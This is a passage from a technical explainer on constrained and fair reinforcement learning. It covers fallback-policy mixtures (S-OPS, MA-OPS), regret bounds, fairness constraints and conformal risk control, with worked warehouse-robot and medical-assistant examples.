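When L is greater than 1, the best fair policy increases the approval probability linearly with the score, from 0 at 1/2 − 1/(2L) to 1 at 1/2 + 1/(2L). With L = 5, the lender randomises only for scores between 0.4 and 0.6. An applicant who scores 0.49 has a 45% chance of approval, and one who scores 0.51 has a 55% chance.

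At a distance t from the cut-off, the lender makes the less profitable decision with probability 1/2 − Lt and loses t each time. Adding up both sides of the cut-off gives the cost of fairness:

2 ∫ t(1/2 − Lt) dt = 2 × [1/(16L²) − 1/(24L²)] = 1/(24L²),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1/(2L). For L = 5, the cost is 1/600 per applicant, or 1.3% of the gain of 1/8. Doubling L to 10 cuts the cost to a quarter.

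When L is at most 1, the approval probability can't rise from 0 to 1, and the lender loses 1/8 − L/12. This is a third of the gain at L = 1 and all of it at L = 0, where everyone has the same chance of approval.

Xue and colleagues prove that the lost reward is also proportional to 1/L², up to constant factors, when applicants have several characteristics and L is large. They assume that the difference in reward between the two actions is linear in those characteristics, and that no region of the space of characteristics has too few or too many applicants. The lost reward is the share of applicants for whom the lender randomises multiplied by the loss from a wrong decision about one of them, and both shrink in proportion to 1/L.

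The best policy randomises only within a distance of 1/L from the boundary where both actions are equally good. If an applicant is further than that on the profitable side and has an approval probability below 1, the lender could raise it to 1 and raise similar applicants' probabilities just enough to satisfy the constraint. A probability can fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L, so these increases affect only applicants whom it is profitable to approve. They therefore increase the return, which means the original policy wasn't the best one. Since the reward difference grows linearly from the boundary, randomisation occurs only where that difference is of order 1/L or less.

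The best transition also depends on how many applicants are on each side of the cut-off. If more are just above it than just below it, the lender should start approving people at lower scores. The lender must therefore learn the distribution of applicants as well as the rewards, which slows learning when applicants have four or more characteristics.

In a test on the income data, Xue and colleagues rewarded correct predictions and allowed 32,768 decisions. Raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased average accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8%. On a set of job applicants, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.5%. The income figures are less impressive than they look, because predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time if the share of high earners is similar to the one Noriega-Campero and colleagues report. They found that only 25% of people in that data set earn more than $50,000.

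#### Separate draws or a shared one

Xue and colleagues emphasise that their constraint applies to chances, so similar people may still receive different decisions. With L = 5 and a separate draw for each applicant, the applicants with 0.49 and 0.51 get different decisions 50.5% of the time. Two applicants who both have 0.55 get different decisions 37.5% of the time, although a fixed cut-off would always treat them the same.

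The lender can avoid most of this by drawing once a day for everyone. Each morning, it picks a cut-off uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6 and approves every applicant above it. An applicant with score x in that range is still approved with probability 5(x − 0.4), so the policy is equally fair by the Lipschitz definition and has the same expected return. But if the applicants with scores 0.49 and 0.51 apply on the same day, they get different decisions only when the cut-off falls between their scores, which happens 10% of the time. Applicants with identical scores on the same day always get the same decision. However, results vary more from day to day, which matters if the lender has a limited daily budget.

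### Fair on average, unfair in many cases

A constraint on the average can hide poor treatment in individual cases, just as a limit on average collisions permits some dangerous shifts. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019) discusses this problem for video uploads at Facebook. Higher video quality makes uploads more likely to fail. If a new policy only has to keep overall reliability close to its current level, it could leave low-quality uploads as reliable as before and make high-quality ones fail more often.

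In one simulation, an agent chose among 100 actions, each with an unknown reward and an unknown second measure, such as reliability. Each choice was supposed to keep the expected value of the second measure at or above 1 − α times its value under the current policy. The simulation compared three algorithms across 1,000 randomly generated problems.

One algorithm, adapted from earlier work, enforced the limit only on the running total. It learned to combine actions well above the limit with others below it. For larger values of α, it broke the limit on individual choices more than 40% of the time. A version that applied the same cautious estimates to each choice always met the limit but hardly departed from the current policy.

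Daulton and colleagues' algorithm samples a reward model from its current posterior and takes the best action that meets the limit under that model. It occasionally broke the limit, mostly early on, but its final policy usually met the limit. It earned less reward than the algorithm that controlled only the total.

The simulation doesn't show that any particular group would suffer, because the current policy always took the same action and the simulated choices didn't belong to different kinds of user. If an agent mixes good and bad actions regardless of who is affected, everyone faces the same risk. Unequal treatment arises when the agent can tell users apart and benefits from concentrating the bad actions on some of them, as happened with the ranking rule and delivery crews in the warehouse. Daulton and colleagues add that a constraint relative to the current policy preserves any unfairness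 already in that policy.

### Group fairness over many steps

In reinforcement learning, groups can end up with different returns because the environment responds to them differently. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) requires the expected returns of any two groups to differ by at most ε on every task. For example, a recommender system might have to serve older and younger users about equally well in both clicks and long-term engagement.

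In an episode-level mixture, the gap between two groups is linear in the optimised policy's weight, so the usual formula applies. Suppose the largest allowed gap, ε, is 5 points, and the fallback favours the first group by 2 points while the optimised policy favours it by 17. The margin is 3 and the excess is 12, so the optimised policy can have a weight of up to 3/(3 + 12), or 0.2. If the fallback favoured the second group by 2 points instead, the margin would be 7 and the weight could rise to 7/19, or about 0.37. The best fallback for a fairness constraint may therefore be one that slightly favours the group the optimised policy disadvantages.

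Each pair of groups has two limits per task, one for each direction of the gap. With five groups and three tasks there are 60 limits, and the strictest one determines the weight.

Song and colleagues use such a mixture only in their proof about regret. Their algorithm begins with a fallback whose gap is known to be below ε. Before each episode, it calculates the largest plausible gap given the data so far, by comparing an optimistic estimate of one group's return with a pessimistic estimate of the other's. If the fallback's gap is still too uncertain, it runs the fallback to collect more data. Otherwise, it runs the most promising policy whose largest plausible gap is within ε. With high probability, the fairness limit holds in every episode.

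In a small simulation used to test the algorithm, an agent swims up a river with seven positions. Two groups faced different currents, and the two tasks were reaching the far end and getting past the third position. An earlier algorithm that enforced fairness only on the first task was about as fair as the new one on that task, but it exceeded the limit by a wide margin on the second. Fairness on one measure is therefore weak evidence of fairness on another, even when the tasks are closely related.

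Levelling down can occur here too. Song and colleagues let each group have its own policy, and in their model one group's results don't affect another's. With a single task, if the groups' best achievable returns differ by more than ε, the best solution gives the worse-off group its best policy and caps the other group's return at ε above that. They justify the constraint partly by citing feedback loops, in which a platform serves its majority users best and drives minority users away. Preventing such a loop would benefit the minority, but their model doesn't include such loops.

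#### One policy for many overlapping groups

Mixing can help the worst-off group when everyone must share a policy and different policies favour different groups.

| Policy | Return, first group | Return, second group | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Equal mixture | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Neither policy is fair on its own, but their gaps between groups have opposite signs and cancel out when the policies are mixed, so the operator doesn't need a fair fallback. The worst-off group gets 65 under the mixture, more than under either policy alone. If the groups are the same size, the average return drops from 70 under policy A to 65 under the mixture.

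The same approach works for overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define nearly 60,000 groups, because a group can require, exclude or ignore each one. A linear program can still find the mixture that gives the worst-off group the highest return. If there are too many policies to list, the operator can build a mixture gradually by repeatedly giving more weight to the groups currently doing worst and finding the best policy for that weighting. The operator then draws one of the resulting policies at random for each episode.

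In every episode of the two-policy example, one group is still 20 points ahead of the other. The differences largely even out for users who return every day, but whether someone who applies for a single loan gets the policy that favours their group depends on the draw.

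## Choosing the mixture while the costs are still being learned

A warehouse that has only run the slow policy has no collision data for the fast one. The robot can only collect that data by driving fast, yet the limit of 0.10 expected collisions applies from the first shift. It can stay within the limit by putting the highest expected collision count consistent with the data into the weight formula. The fast policy then gets a tiny weight at first, and the weight grows as the robot collects more data.

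### How S-OPS sets the weight

Stradi and colleagues call their version of this method Safe Optimistic Policy Search, or S-OPS. They assume each action's harm follows a fixed but unknown distribution, but rewards may change in any way from one episode to the next, as if an opponent chose them. The agent sees rewards and harms only for the actions it takes, and it doesn't know in advance how actions move it between states.

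Before each episode, S-OPS searches for a promising policy. For every action in every state, it keeps the average harm seen so far and an uncertainty that shrinks with the number of visits. The search uses the average minus the uncertainty as a low estimate of each harm. It starts from the policy it last found, shifts probability towards actions that have earned more reward, and moves to the nearest policy whose cost is within the threshold under the low estimates. This optimism stops the agent from ruling out a good policy for lack of data. As long as the true harms lie within the uncertainty, every policy that satisfies the constraint remains available.

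The policy it finds may still break the constraint, so S-OPS then calculates how high its cost could be. It takes the average harm plus the uncertainty for each action, multiplies it by the highest visit frequency consistent with the movements seen so far, and adds up the results. If this upper bound U exceeds the threshold, S-OPS runs the fallback with probability

1 − w = (U − τ)/(U − c0),

which is the known-cost formula with U in place of the policy's cost. If U is within the threshold, the fallback isn't needed. One draw settles the whole episode. The mixture's expected cost is at most τ whenever the policy's true cost is at most U.

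Suppose the search picks the fast policy, and the data show only that its cost is at most 0.60. The fallback then runs with probability 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91. The mixture's true cost is about 0.073, so part of the 0.10 allowance goes unused, and its return is 63.6. If the bound tightens to 0.30, the fast policy's true cost, the fallback probability falls to 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. The mixture then uses the full allowance and returns 68, the same as when the operator knows the costs.

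There are no data in the first episode, so U is the largest possible cost. If a shift can't include more than ten collisions, the new policy gets a weight of 0.05/9.95, or about one shift in 199. This keeps the expected cost of the first shift within the limit before a policy is drawn. But S-OPS begins with a policy that picks every action uniformly at random, so there is a 0.5% chance that the robot drives at random for the entire shift.

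### Where the data come from

Slow shifts provide little information about fast driving, so the data that tighten the bound come mainly from fast shifts. These continue because the weight on the new policy never reaches zero. At a bound of 0.60, the robot runs ten slow shifts for each fast one. For a bound of U, it needs (U − τ)/d slow shifts per fast shift, where τ is the cost limit and d is the fallback's margin below it.

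Suppose the average in the collision log is 0.30 and the uncertainty after n fast shifts is ±3/√n. After 100 fast shifts, the fast policy's cost could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60. After 225, the range is 0.10 to 0.50. Going from 100 to 225 fast shifts takes about 1,225 shifts in total, of which 1,100 are slow.

Beyond that point, even the low figure for the fast policy exceeds 0.10, so the search drops that policy. An operator who kept it would end up using the slow policy for 80% of shifts, the share that the known costs require. S-OPS instead moves towards the best policy that satisfies the constraint, such as the combination of careful and slow that returns 81.4. As the upper bound on that policy's cost approaches 0.10, the fallback's probability approaches zero.

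The uncertainty in the published algorithm shrinks much more slowly than in this illustration. For an action that the agent has tried in N episodes, it is

√(4 ln(T|X||A|m/δ)/N),

capped at 1. Here T is the number of episodes, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of constraints and δ controls the probability of failure. With 10,000 shifts, 1,000 pairs of state and action, one constraint and δ = 0.05, the uncertainty reaches 0.1 after about 7,600 visits. At a junction where the true chance of a collision is 0.01, it takes about 760,000 visits to bring the uncertainty down to 0.01. The formula suits harms that are common and vary a lot. For rare collisions, an operator would want a bound that takes their rarity into account.

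### Why regret grows with 1/d rather than 1/d²

Regret is the total return lost during learning, compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Stradi and colleagues proved that S-OPS's regret is at most of order √T/d² when d is below 1, ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. The average loss per episode therefore goes to zero, but the bound is very large when the margin d is small. Zuo and Stradi reduced the bound to √T/d, which removes a factor of 20 when the margin is 0.05. They changed the proof rather than the method, so the robot would lose as much return as before, but its operator can guarantee a tighter limit on that loss.

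The new proof uses the same balance as the known-cost formula, w e = (1 − w) d, except that e = U − τ is now the amount by which the upper bound exceeds the threshold. Dividing by d gives

1 − w = w e/d.

Summing 1 − w over all episodes gives the expected number of times the fallback runs. On the right, each e is multiplied by w, the probability that the agent runs the exploratory policy and collects data that shrink e, so in expectation only exploratory episodes add to the sum. The uncertainty after n such episodes is of order 1/√n, so the sum grows like √T and the fallback runs at most about √T/d times.

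In the illustration, the search accepts a policy only if its low figure is within the threshold, so e is at most twice the uncertainty, or 6/√n. The robot therefore needs at most 120/√n slow shifts per exploratory shift. The first 10,000 exploratory shifts need at most about 24,000 slow ones, and the next 30,000 need at most about 24,000 more.

The original proof summed the uncertainty over all episodes, including those in which the fallback ran and the agent learned nothing new about the other policy. To account for those episodes, it used the lowest possible probability of exploring, about d/L for an episode of L steps. This introduced a second factor of 1/d.

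Regret comes from errors in estimating losses as well as from the fallback's lower return. The agent sees losses only for the actions it takes, so S-OPS divides each observed loss by roughly the probability of observing it. For example, a loss with a 5% chance of being observed is multiplied by about 20. These estimates are noisy when exploration is rare, and their contribution to regret also grows with 1/d.

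### Paying for caution with optimism about reward

An agent can also be cautious while searching for a policy. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) studies one-step decisions in which rewards and costs have fixed distributions and lie between 0 and 1. The agent knows one safe action and its cost. The paper's algorithm, OPLB, considers only policies whose upper cost estimate is within the threshold and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

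Such caution about cost can rule out the best policy. OPLB compensates by exaggerating the uncertainty about reward. The proof finds how much exaggeration is enough by considering a mixture of the best policy and the fallback, but the algorithm doesn't need to run that mixture.

Let u be the uncertainty about the best policy's reward and cost, taken to be the same for simplicity. The cost estimate may be u too high, and OPLB adds another u for caution. The best policy can therefore appear to exceed the threshold by up to 2u. If the agent mixed it with the safe action, it could still have a weight of

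d/(d + 2u).

OPLB scores each policy by its estimated reward plus α times the uncertainty. The estimate may be u too low, so the best policy, with true reward r, would score at least r + (α − 1)u. The mixture scores at least

[d/(d + 2u)] × [r + (α − 1)u].

This is at least r whenever (α − 1)d ≥ 2r. Since r is at most 1, α = 1 + 2/d is large enough. The agent chooses the policy with the highest score, so that policy's score is also at least r. Any shortfall in its actual reward is due to overestimation, which is at most (α + 1) times the uncertainty about the chosen policy. These uncertainties add up to order √T, and since α is of order 1/d, the regret is of order √T/d.

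With a margin of 0.05, α is 41. To avoid ever testing a policy whose cost looks too high, the agent spends a lot of time on safe policies whose rewards are uncertain. In a simulation with four actions, Pacchiano and colleagues lowered the threshold towards the safe action's cost, and regret grew as the margin shrank.

OPLB may still randomise between two actions, but neither has to be the fallback. If the operator doesn't know the fallback's cost, the agent can start by running only the fallback until its cautious estimate of the margin is at least half the true value.

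### Earning a budget for exploration

In the *conservative bandit* problem, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent can explore less early on to explore more later. Pacchiano and colleagues describe the constraint as a limit on how far the agent's total reward may fall below what the baseline would have earned. This limit is a fixed fraction of the baseline's total.

Suppose the slow policy earns 60 per shift and the robot's total must stay at or above 90% of what the slow policy would have earned. After nine slow shifts the robot has earned 540, which is 90% of what ten slow shifts would earn. On the tenth shift it can therefore try any policy, even one that might earn nothing. If the new policy earns more than 54, the surplus goes towards the next experiment.

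Under S-OPS and OPLB, the robot can't save up unused risk this way. Even after a hundred slow shifts, its expected collisions on the next shift can't exceed 0.10. It has to explore within that limit on every shift, by giving the uncertain policy a small probability from the start.

### Finding a better fallback first

The known fallback may have a much smaller usable margin than the safest policy. Suppose the gentler route plan costs 0.01 and no policy is safer, but the operator knows only that the slow policy costs at most 0.08. The usable margin d is then 0.02, while the Slater margin ρ is 0.09.

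Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, searches for a fallback with a larger margin before optimizing for reward. It finds the policy with the largest margin under the low estimates of the costs, then calculates that policy's margin under the high estimates. If the policy isn't yet known to be safe, MA-OPS mixes it with the known fallback by the S-OPS rule, so every episode of the search also satisfies the constraint.

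The search ends when the known fallback or the new policy has a guaranteed margin of at least half the optimistic estimate. Since the optimistic estimate is at least ρ, the margin is then at least ρ/2. In the example, MA-OPS would end up with a fallback whose guaranteed margin is at least 0.045. This could be the slow policy, if the new data show that it is safer than it appeared from the log. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with this fallback for the remaining episodes.

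A short calculation shows how long the search takes. While it continues, the gap between the optimistic and cautious margins of each policy it tries is more than ρ/2. These gaps come from uncertainty, so over N exploratory episodes they add up to at most C√N, where C depends on the size of the problem. Hence

Nρ/2 < C√N, and so N < 4C²/ρ².

The fallback runs at most about (sum of gaps)/d times in between, which is of order C²/(dρ). Because d is at most ρ, this term also covers the exploratory episodes. The total regret is of order

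√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The known fallback's margin now affects only a term in the bound that doesn't grow with T. But this term can be large, because it grows with the cube of the number of states, while the √T term grows only linearly with that number. With 100 states, 4 actions and the margins above, the bound for MA-OPS drops below the bound for S-OPS only after about 80 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both bounds describe the worst case, so the search may become worthwhile much sooner in practice. Zuo and Stradi's results are purely theoretical, so they don't show whether it does.

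#### No safe algorithm can do much better

Zuo and Stradi also prove that any algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every episode must sometimes have regret of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). Their proof uses pairs of one-step problems, each with three actions, that look almost the same to the agent.

The argument for √T/ρ compares two problems. An attractive action has an average cost exactly at the threshold in one and about 1/√T above it in the other. T observations aren't enough to tell the two apart reliably. To be safe in both, the agent must give less attractive actions a probability of about 1/(ρ√T) in every episode, which is e/(d + e) with an excess e of about 1/√T and a margin d of ρ. If the attractive action was within the limit, this caution was unnecessary, and the reward lost to it over T episodes adds up to about √T/ρ.

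The argument for 1/(dρ) uses a pair of problems, each with a poor fallback of margin d and two attractive actions, one of which has margin ρ. The problems differ only in that the two attractive actions' cost distributions are swapped. Until the agent knows which action is which, it can give the two a combined probability of only about d/ρ. Each time it tries one, it gains information of order ρ², because the costs are hard to tell apart when ρ is small. It therefore gains about dρ per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to identify the safe action. In each of those episodes it loses a fixed amount of return, because it mostly runs the fallback.

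#### How the guarantees compare

OptPess-LP (2021) and DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues, 2025) extend the approach of combining cautious cost estimates with optimistic reward estimates to problems with many steps. Both repeatedly solve a linear program based on what the agent has learned about its environment, and they require rewards to come from a fixed distribution.

Stradi and colleagues also offer an algorithm, CV-OPS, for agents with no known fallback. It sets a learning method that chooses policies to reduce violations against one that keeps shifting weight to the most violated constraint. Once the results show a clear margin, CV-OPS takes its fallback from the policies it has tried and switches to S-OPS. It breaks the constraint during the search, but the total violation has a limit that doesn't depend on T.

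| Algorithm | Rewards | Known at the start | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPLB | Fixed distribution, one step | Safe action | √T/d | 0 |
| OptPess-LP | Fixed distribution | Fallback | √T/d + 1/d² | 0 |
| DOPE+ | Fixed distribution | Fallback | √T/d + 1/d² | 0 |
| S-OPS, original proof | Arbitrary | Fallback | √T/d² | 0 |
| S-OPS, new proof | Arbitrary | Fallback | √T/d | 0 |
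| CV-OPS | Arbitrary | Nothing | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ |
| MA-OPS | Arbitrary | Fallback | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 0 |

The bounds apply to margins below 1 and omit constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. Every algorithm except CV-OPS needs to know the fallback's cost or an upper bound on it. With ρ = 0.09, the term 1/ρ⁴ is about 15,000, so an operator who has any safe policy should use it.

### Raising the weight from zero

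Experience in a simulator can replace much of the exploration. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers an agent that trains on many simulated tasks and then faces a new task of the same kind in the real world. The agent is allowed to break the constraint in the simulator but not in the real task.

During training, the agent collects enough tasks that almost any new one will closely resemble a task in the collection. It learns a nearly optimal policy for each and records that policy's expected return and cost. It also learns a single fallback that satisfies the constraint in every task with a margin of at least ξ.

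In the real task, the agent picks the candidate policy with the highest predicted return, gives it a weight of zero and runs only the fallback. It checks whether the observed returns and costs match the predictions. If they differ by more than chance and training error can explain, it discards the candidate and starts the next one at zero. If they match for long enough, it raises the weight.

The first increase gives the candidate a weight of roughly d/(d + e), where e is the worst possible excess. Ignoring training error, each later increase multiplies the odds of running the fallback by 2/3. If the weight starts at 0.01, where those odds are 99 to 1, it passes 0.5 after 12 increases and 0.99 after 23. The weight can approach 1 because the right candidate, unlike the fast policy, nearly satisfies the constraint on its own.

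Measuring a mixture's cost also gives an upper bound on the candidate policy's own cost. Suppose the robot gives a candidate a weight of 0.01 and finds that the mixture costs at most 0.075. The slow policy accounts for 0.0495 of this, so the candidate's own cost is at most (0.075 − 0.0495)/0.01 = 2.55. The weight formula then allows a weight of 0.05/2.50 = 0.02, twice the starting weight.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent runs in the real task satisfies the constraint. The regret depends on how many tasks are needed to cover the range of possible tasks, rather than on the number of states and actions. That number grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the tasks can vary, so training helps little when there are many. Part of the regret also grows in proportion to the number of episodes, because a policy trained on a similar task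 never exactly fits the real one.

The test environment for the method is a 7 × 7 grid in which an agent must reach a goal without spending too long in unsafe cells. The tasks differ in how often the agent moves at random. The best route is a shortcut between the unsafe cells when this noise is low, and a longer path around the edge when it is higher. The fallback is the best policy for the highest noise level.

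Over ten test tasks, the method had about half the regret of the best of three alternatives, which included DOPE+ and another method that also learned from training tasks. All four started from the same fallback and stayed within the limit. The test suits the method, since a single number describes each task and any policy that is safe at the highest noise level is safe at all the others. But a real warehouse could differ from its simulator in layout, floor grip and human behaviour at once. The guarantee also assumes that real tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave other cases to future work.

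### Zero violation needs more data, even in a simulator

A small Slater margin also raises the number of samples needed for strict feasibility when the agent learns in a simulator. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, bound how many times an agent must query a simulator to find a good policy. Only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint, so the agent can violate it while learning.

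Their algorithm uses the Lagrangian method with estimated costs and returns an equal mixture of all the policies it finds along the way. If the estimates have an error of at most f, the mixture can exceed the limit by up to 6f and lose up to 4f in return. Tightening the threshold removes the violation, but the mixture can then lose up to

16f/(ρ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. To keep the same return, f must be smaller by a factor of ρ(1 − γ)/4. The number of samples grows with 1/f², so it increases by a factor of order 1/(ρ²(1 − γ)²).

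The total cost in this setting is at most 1/(1 − γ), so ρ(1 − γ) is the Slater margin as a share of the largest possible cost. At a 5% share, zero violation takes about 400 times as many samples as a small violation, ignoring constants. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* finds the same factor of 1/ρ² for systems that run indefinitely, where costs are averages between 0 and 1. It also proves that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case.

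S-OPS fits the same pattern, since its average loss per episode after T episodes is of order 1/(d√T), which falls to ε after about 1/(d²ε²) episodes. An operator who can tolerate a tiny violation, say 0.101 expected collisions instead of 0.10, should therefore state that tolerance in the constraint. Allowing the final policy to miss the threshold slightly removes the 1/d² factor altogether, whereas raising the threshold to 0.101 only increases the slow policy's margin from 0.050 to 0.051.

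### When the costs change or the data mislead

S-OPS and MA-OPS let rewards change arbitrarily but need each action's harm to keep the same distribution. If that distribution changes, old data can make the upper bound too low. Suppose the warehouse begins to admit visitors after 900 fast shifts, which raises the fast policy's cost from 0.30 to 0.50. After another 100 fast shifts, the average in the log is only 0.32. With an uncertainty of 3/√1000, the upper bound is about 0.415, and the robot runs fast on 13.7% of shifts. The mixture's true cost is then 0.112, which is over the limit, even though the cost calculated from the upper bound is within it. Discarding old data would make the bound respond faster, but it would also increase the uncertainty and therefore the share of slow shifts.

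Safety also depends on all the uncertainty ranges being right at the same time. Stradi and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − 5δ, so an operator who wants 95% confidence must set δ to 0.01. The remaining 5% is the chance that at least one range is wrong at some point during the run, not the share of shifts that may exceed the limit. If a range is wrong, the agent may exceed the limit on many shifts before new data correct the estimates.

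As with known costs, the fallback needs a positive margin. Without one, the robot could never try a policy it didn't already know to be safe, so it would never log any fast driving.

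## Calibrating how far to move from a safe policy on past data

The warehouse robot learns nothing about fast driving from its slow shifts, because the slow policy never drives at full speed. Other fallbacks vary their behaviour more. A language model that usually answers cautiously still gives a bold answer now and then, and its operator can record what happened. Prinster and colleagues' method, *conformal policy control*, uses such records to decide, before an untested policy has run, how far an agent can move towards it.

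For example, a medical assistant might get the same kind of question many times. It can refer the patient to a doctor, give general advice or recommend a dose. Each answer is a one-step episode.

| | Refer | Advise | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Optimised policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ratio, optimised to fallback | 0.11 | 3.75 | 30 |

### Capping the ratio

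The method takes the optimised policy's probability for each action but caps it at β times the fallback's. It then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_β(a) = min(π*(a), β π0(a)) / ψ,

where π* is the optimised policy, π0 is the fallback and ψ is the sum of the capped values. With β = 2, the capped values are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.04. They add up to 0.30, so the new probabilities are about 0.33, 0.53 and 0.13.

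| β | Refer | Advise | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 or less | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 3.75 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 30 or more | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If β is very small, every action is capped and dividing by ψ restores the fallback policy, while a very large β caps nothing and leaves the optimised policy unchanged. For values in between, dividing by ψ loosens the cap, so an action can be up to β/ψ times as likely as under the fallback, rather than β times. At β = 2, for example, the assistant gives advice 6.7 times as often as the fallback does.

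Suppose only dose recommendations do harm. At β = 2 the assistant recommends a dose 13% of the time. A plain mixture with the same harm would give the optimised policy a weight of about 0.20, and would give advice 12% of the time, compared with 53% under the cap. Both policies recommend doses equally often, so the plain mixture has the higher return if referrals are more useful than advice. If advice is more useful, the capped policy has the higher return, but the best policy with the same harm would replace every remaining referral with advice. Capping can't find that policy because it limits actions according to how unusual they are for the fallback, not how harmful they are.

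Now suppose the general advice is out of date and is the only harmful action. The fallback gives it 8% of the time, the optimised policy 30% and the capped policy 53%, because capping has moved much of the doses' probability to advice. A capped policy can therefore be riskier than both the fallback and the optimised policy, which is impossible for a plain mixture of the two.

An action that the fallback never takes has zero probability at every β, so the slow warehouse robot would never try full speed under this method, however much data it collected. Language models rarely have this problem because they normally give every answer at least a tiny probability.

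### Estimating a new policy's harm from old data

*Importance weighting* estimates what a policy would cost from data that another policy produced. Each record counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would take that action:

c(π) = average over the fallback's answers of [π(a)/π0(a)] × harm.

If the fallback recommended a harmful dose in 200 of 10,000 answers, its harm rate is 0.02. The optimised policy recommends doses 30 times as often, so its estimated harm rate is 30 × 0.02 = 0.60. The operator can calculate this from the harm in each record and the probability each policy gives to the recorded answer, without a model of medicine.

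Large weights make the estimate unreliable. In a log of 100 answers, each dose adds 0.30 to the estimate for the optimised policy. There is a 13% chance that the log contains no doses, in which case the estimate is zero.

An operator who estimates the cost of many candidate policies and, among those that look safe, picks the one farthest from the safe policy tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. If 20 candidates all break the limit and each has an independent 10% chance of looking safe, the chance that at least one looks safe is 88%. The choice of β therefore needs a guarantee that accounts for this selection bias.

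### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide such a guarantee for a simpler problem. They consider a predictor whose output becomes more cautious as a setting λ rises. For example, a program might mark the parts of a medical image that could belong to a polyp. As λ rises, the program marks more of the image and misses less of the polyp.

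The operator tries each setting on n cases with known answers. If B is the largest possible harm in one case, the operator chooses the smallest λ for which

(sum of the n harms + B)/(n + 1) ≤ τ.

The rule that Joshi and colleagues use for X-rays is the special case in which each harm is either 0 or 1.

The proof starts with a hypothetical operator who also knows the harm in the next case and picks the smallest λ that keeps the average harm over all n + 1 cases within τ. If the order of the cases carries no information, the next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected harm is at most τ. The real operator doesn't know the next harm and uses B instead, so the chosen λ is at least as cautious. If more caution never increases harm, the expected harm is still at most τ.

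The rule is also not overly cautious. If the cases are independent and the harms have no predictable jumps, the expected harm is at least τ − 2B/(n + 1). In the polyp test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images and set a limit of 10% on the average missed share. Over 1,000 random splits, the program missed 9.87% on average.

The last step of the proof fails if more caution can increase harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected harm can then be almost as large as B, whatever the limit. This could happen with the medical assistant when advice is the harmful action, because lowering β from 30 to 3.75 doubles the harm.

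### Searching from cautious to aggressive

Prinster and colleagues search in the opposite direction, starting with the smallest β, which gives the fallback, and raising it until the estimated cost first exceeds the limit. A value of β is therefore acceptable only if it and every smaller value keep the estimated cost within the limit.

Requiring every smaller β to pass the test as well repairs much of the proof. An operator who knew the next case would reach some value β\*, and every smaller value would also have passed that operator's test. The real operator assumes the worst about the next case, and so stops at or before β\*. Without the requirement, stopping before β\* would prove nothing, since a smaller β could be more harmful.

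The condition can also exclude safe policies. Suppose advice is the only harmful action, the limit is 0.35 and the operator knows all the costs. The search stops at β = 0.78, where the assistant gives advice 35% of the time. The optimised policy has a cost of only 0.30, so the operator could safely run it, but the search can't reach it because some policies on the way have costs as high as 0.63.

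As another remedy, Angelopoulos and colleagues had suggested replacing the harm in each case with that case's highest harm at the same setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with making the same replacement in the average harm, which is effectively what the cautious search does. The second approach never gives a higher estimate. For example, if two cases each have a harm of 1 at a different setting and 0 at all others, the average harm never exceeds 0.5, but replacing the harms case by case can give an average of 1.

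#### Why the search order isn't enough

Prinster and colleagues also construct an example in which the cautious search breaks the limit. With a limit of 0.10 and a largest harm of 0.15, it has three cases and four settings:

| | Boldest | Bold | Cautious | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The operator sees two of the three cases, and the remaining one comes next. Because 0.15 is reserved for that case, the harms from the two known cases can add up to at most 0.15. If the operator sees cases 2 and 3, every setting meets this limit, so the operator picks the boldest one, which is the worst for case 1. Seeing cases 1 and 3 leads to the bold setting, which is the worst for case 2, and seeing cases 1 and 2 leads to the cautious setting, which is the worst for case 3. In all three situations, the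 remaining case causes a harm of 0.15.

Replacing a single case changes the chosen setting, and the harm changes sharply with the setting, so a guarantee for the cautious search has to limit both effects. Angelopoulos (2026) independently reaches a similar view in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. He splits the original proof into two parts. The first shows that the choice is stable if more caution never increases harm, and the second shows that a stable choice controls the risk. The second part can then also apply to harm that more caution sometimes increases.

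### A reserve for the next answer

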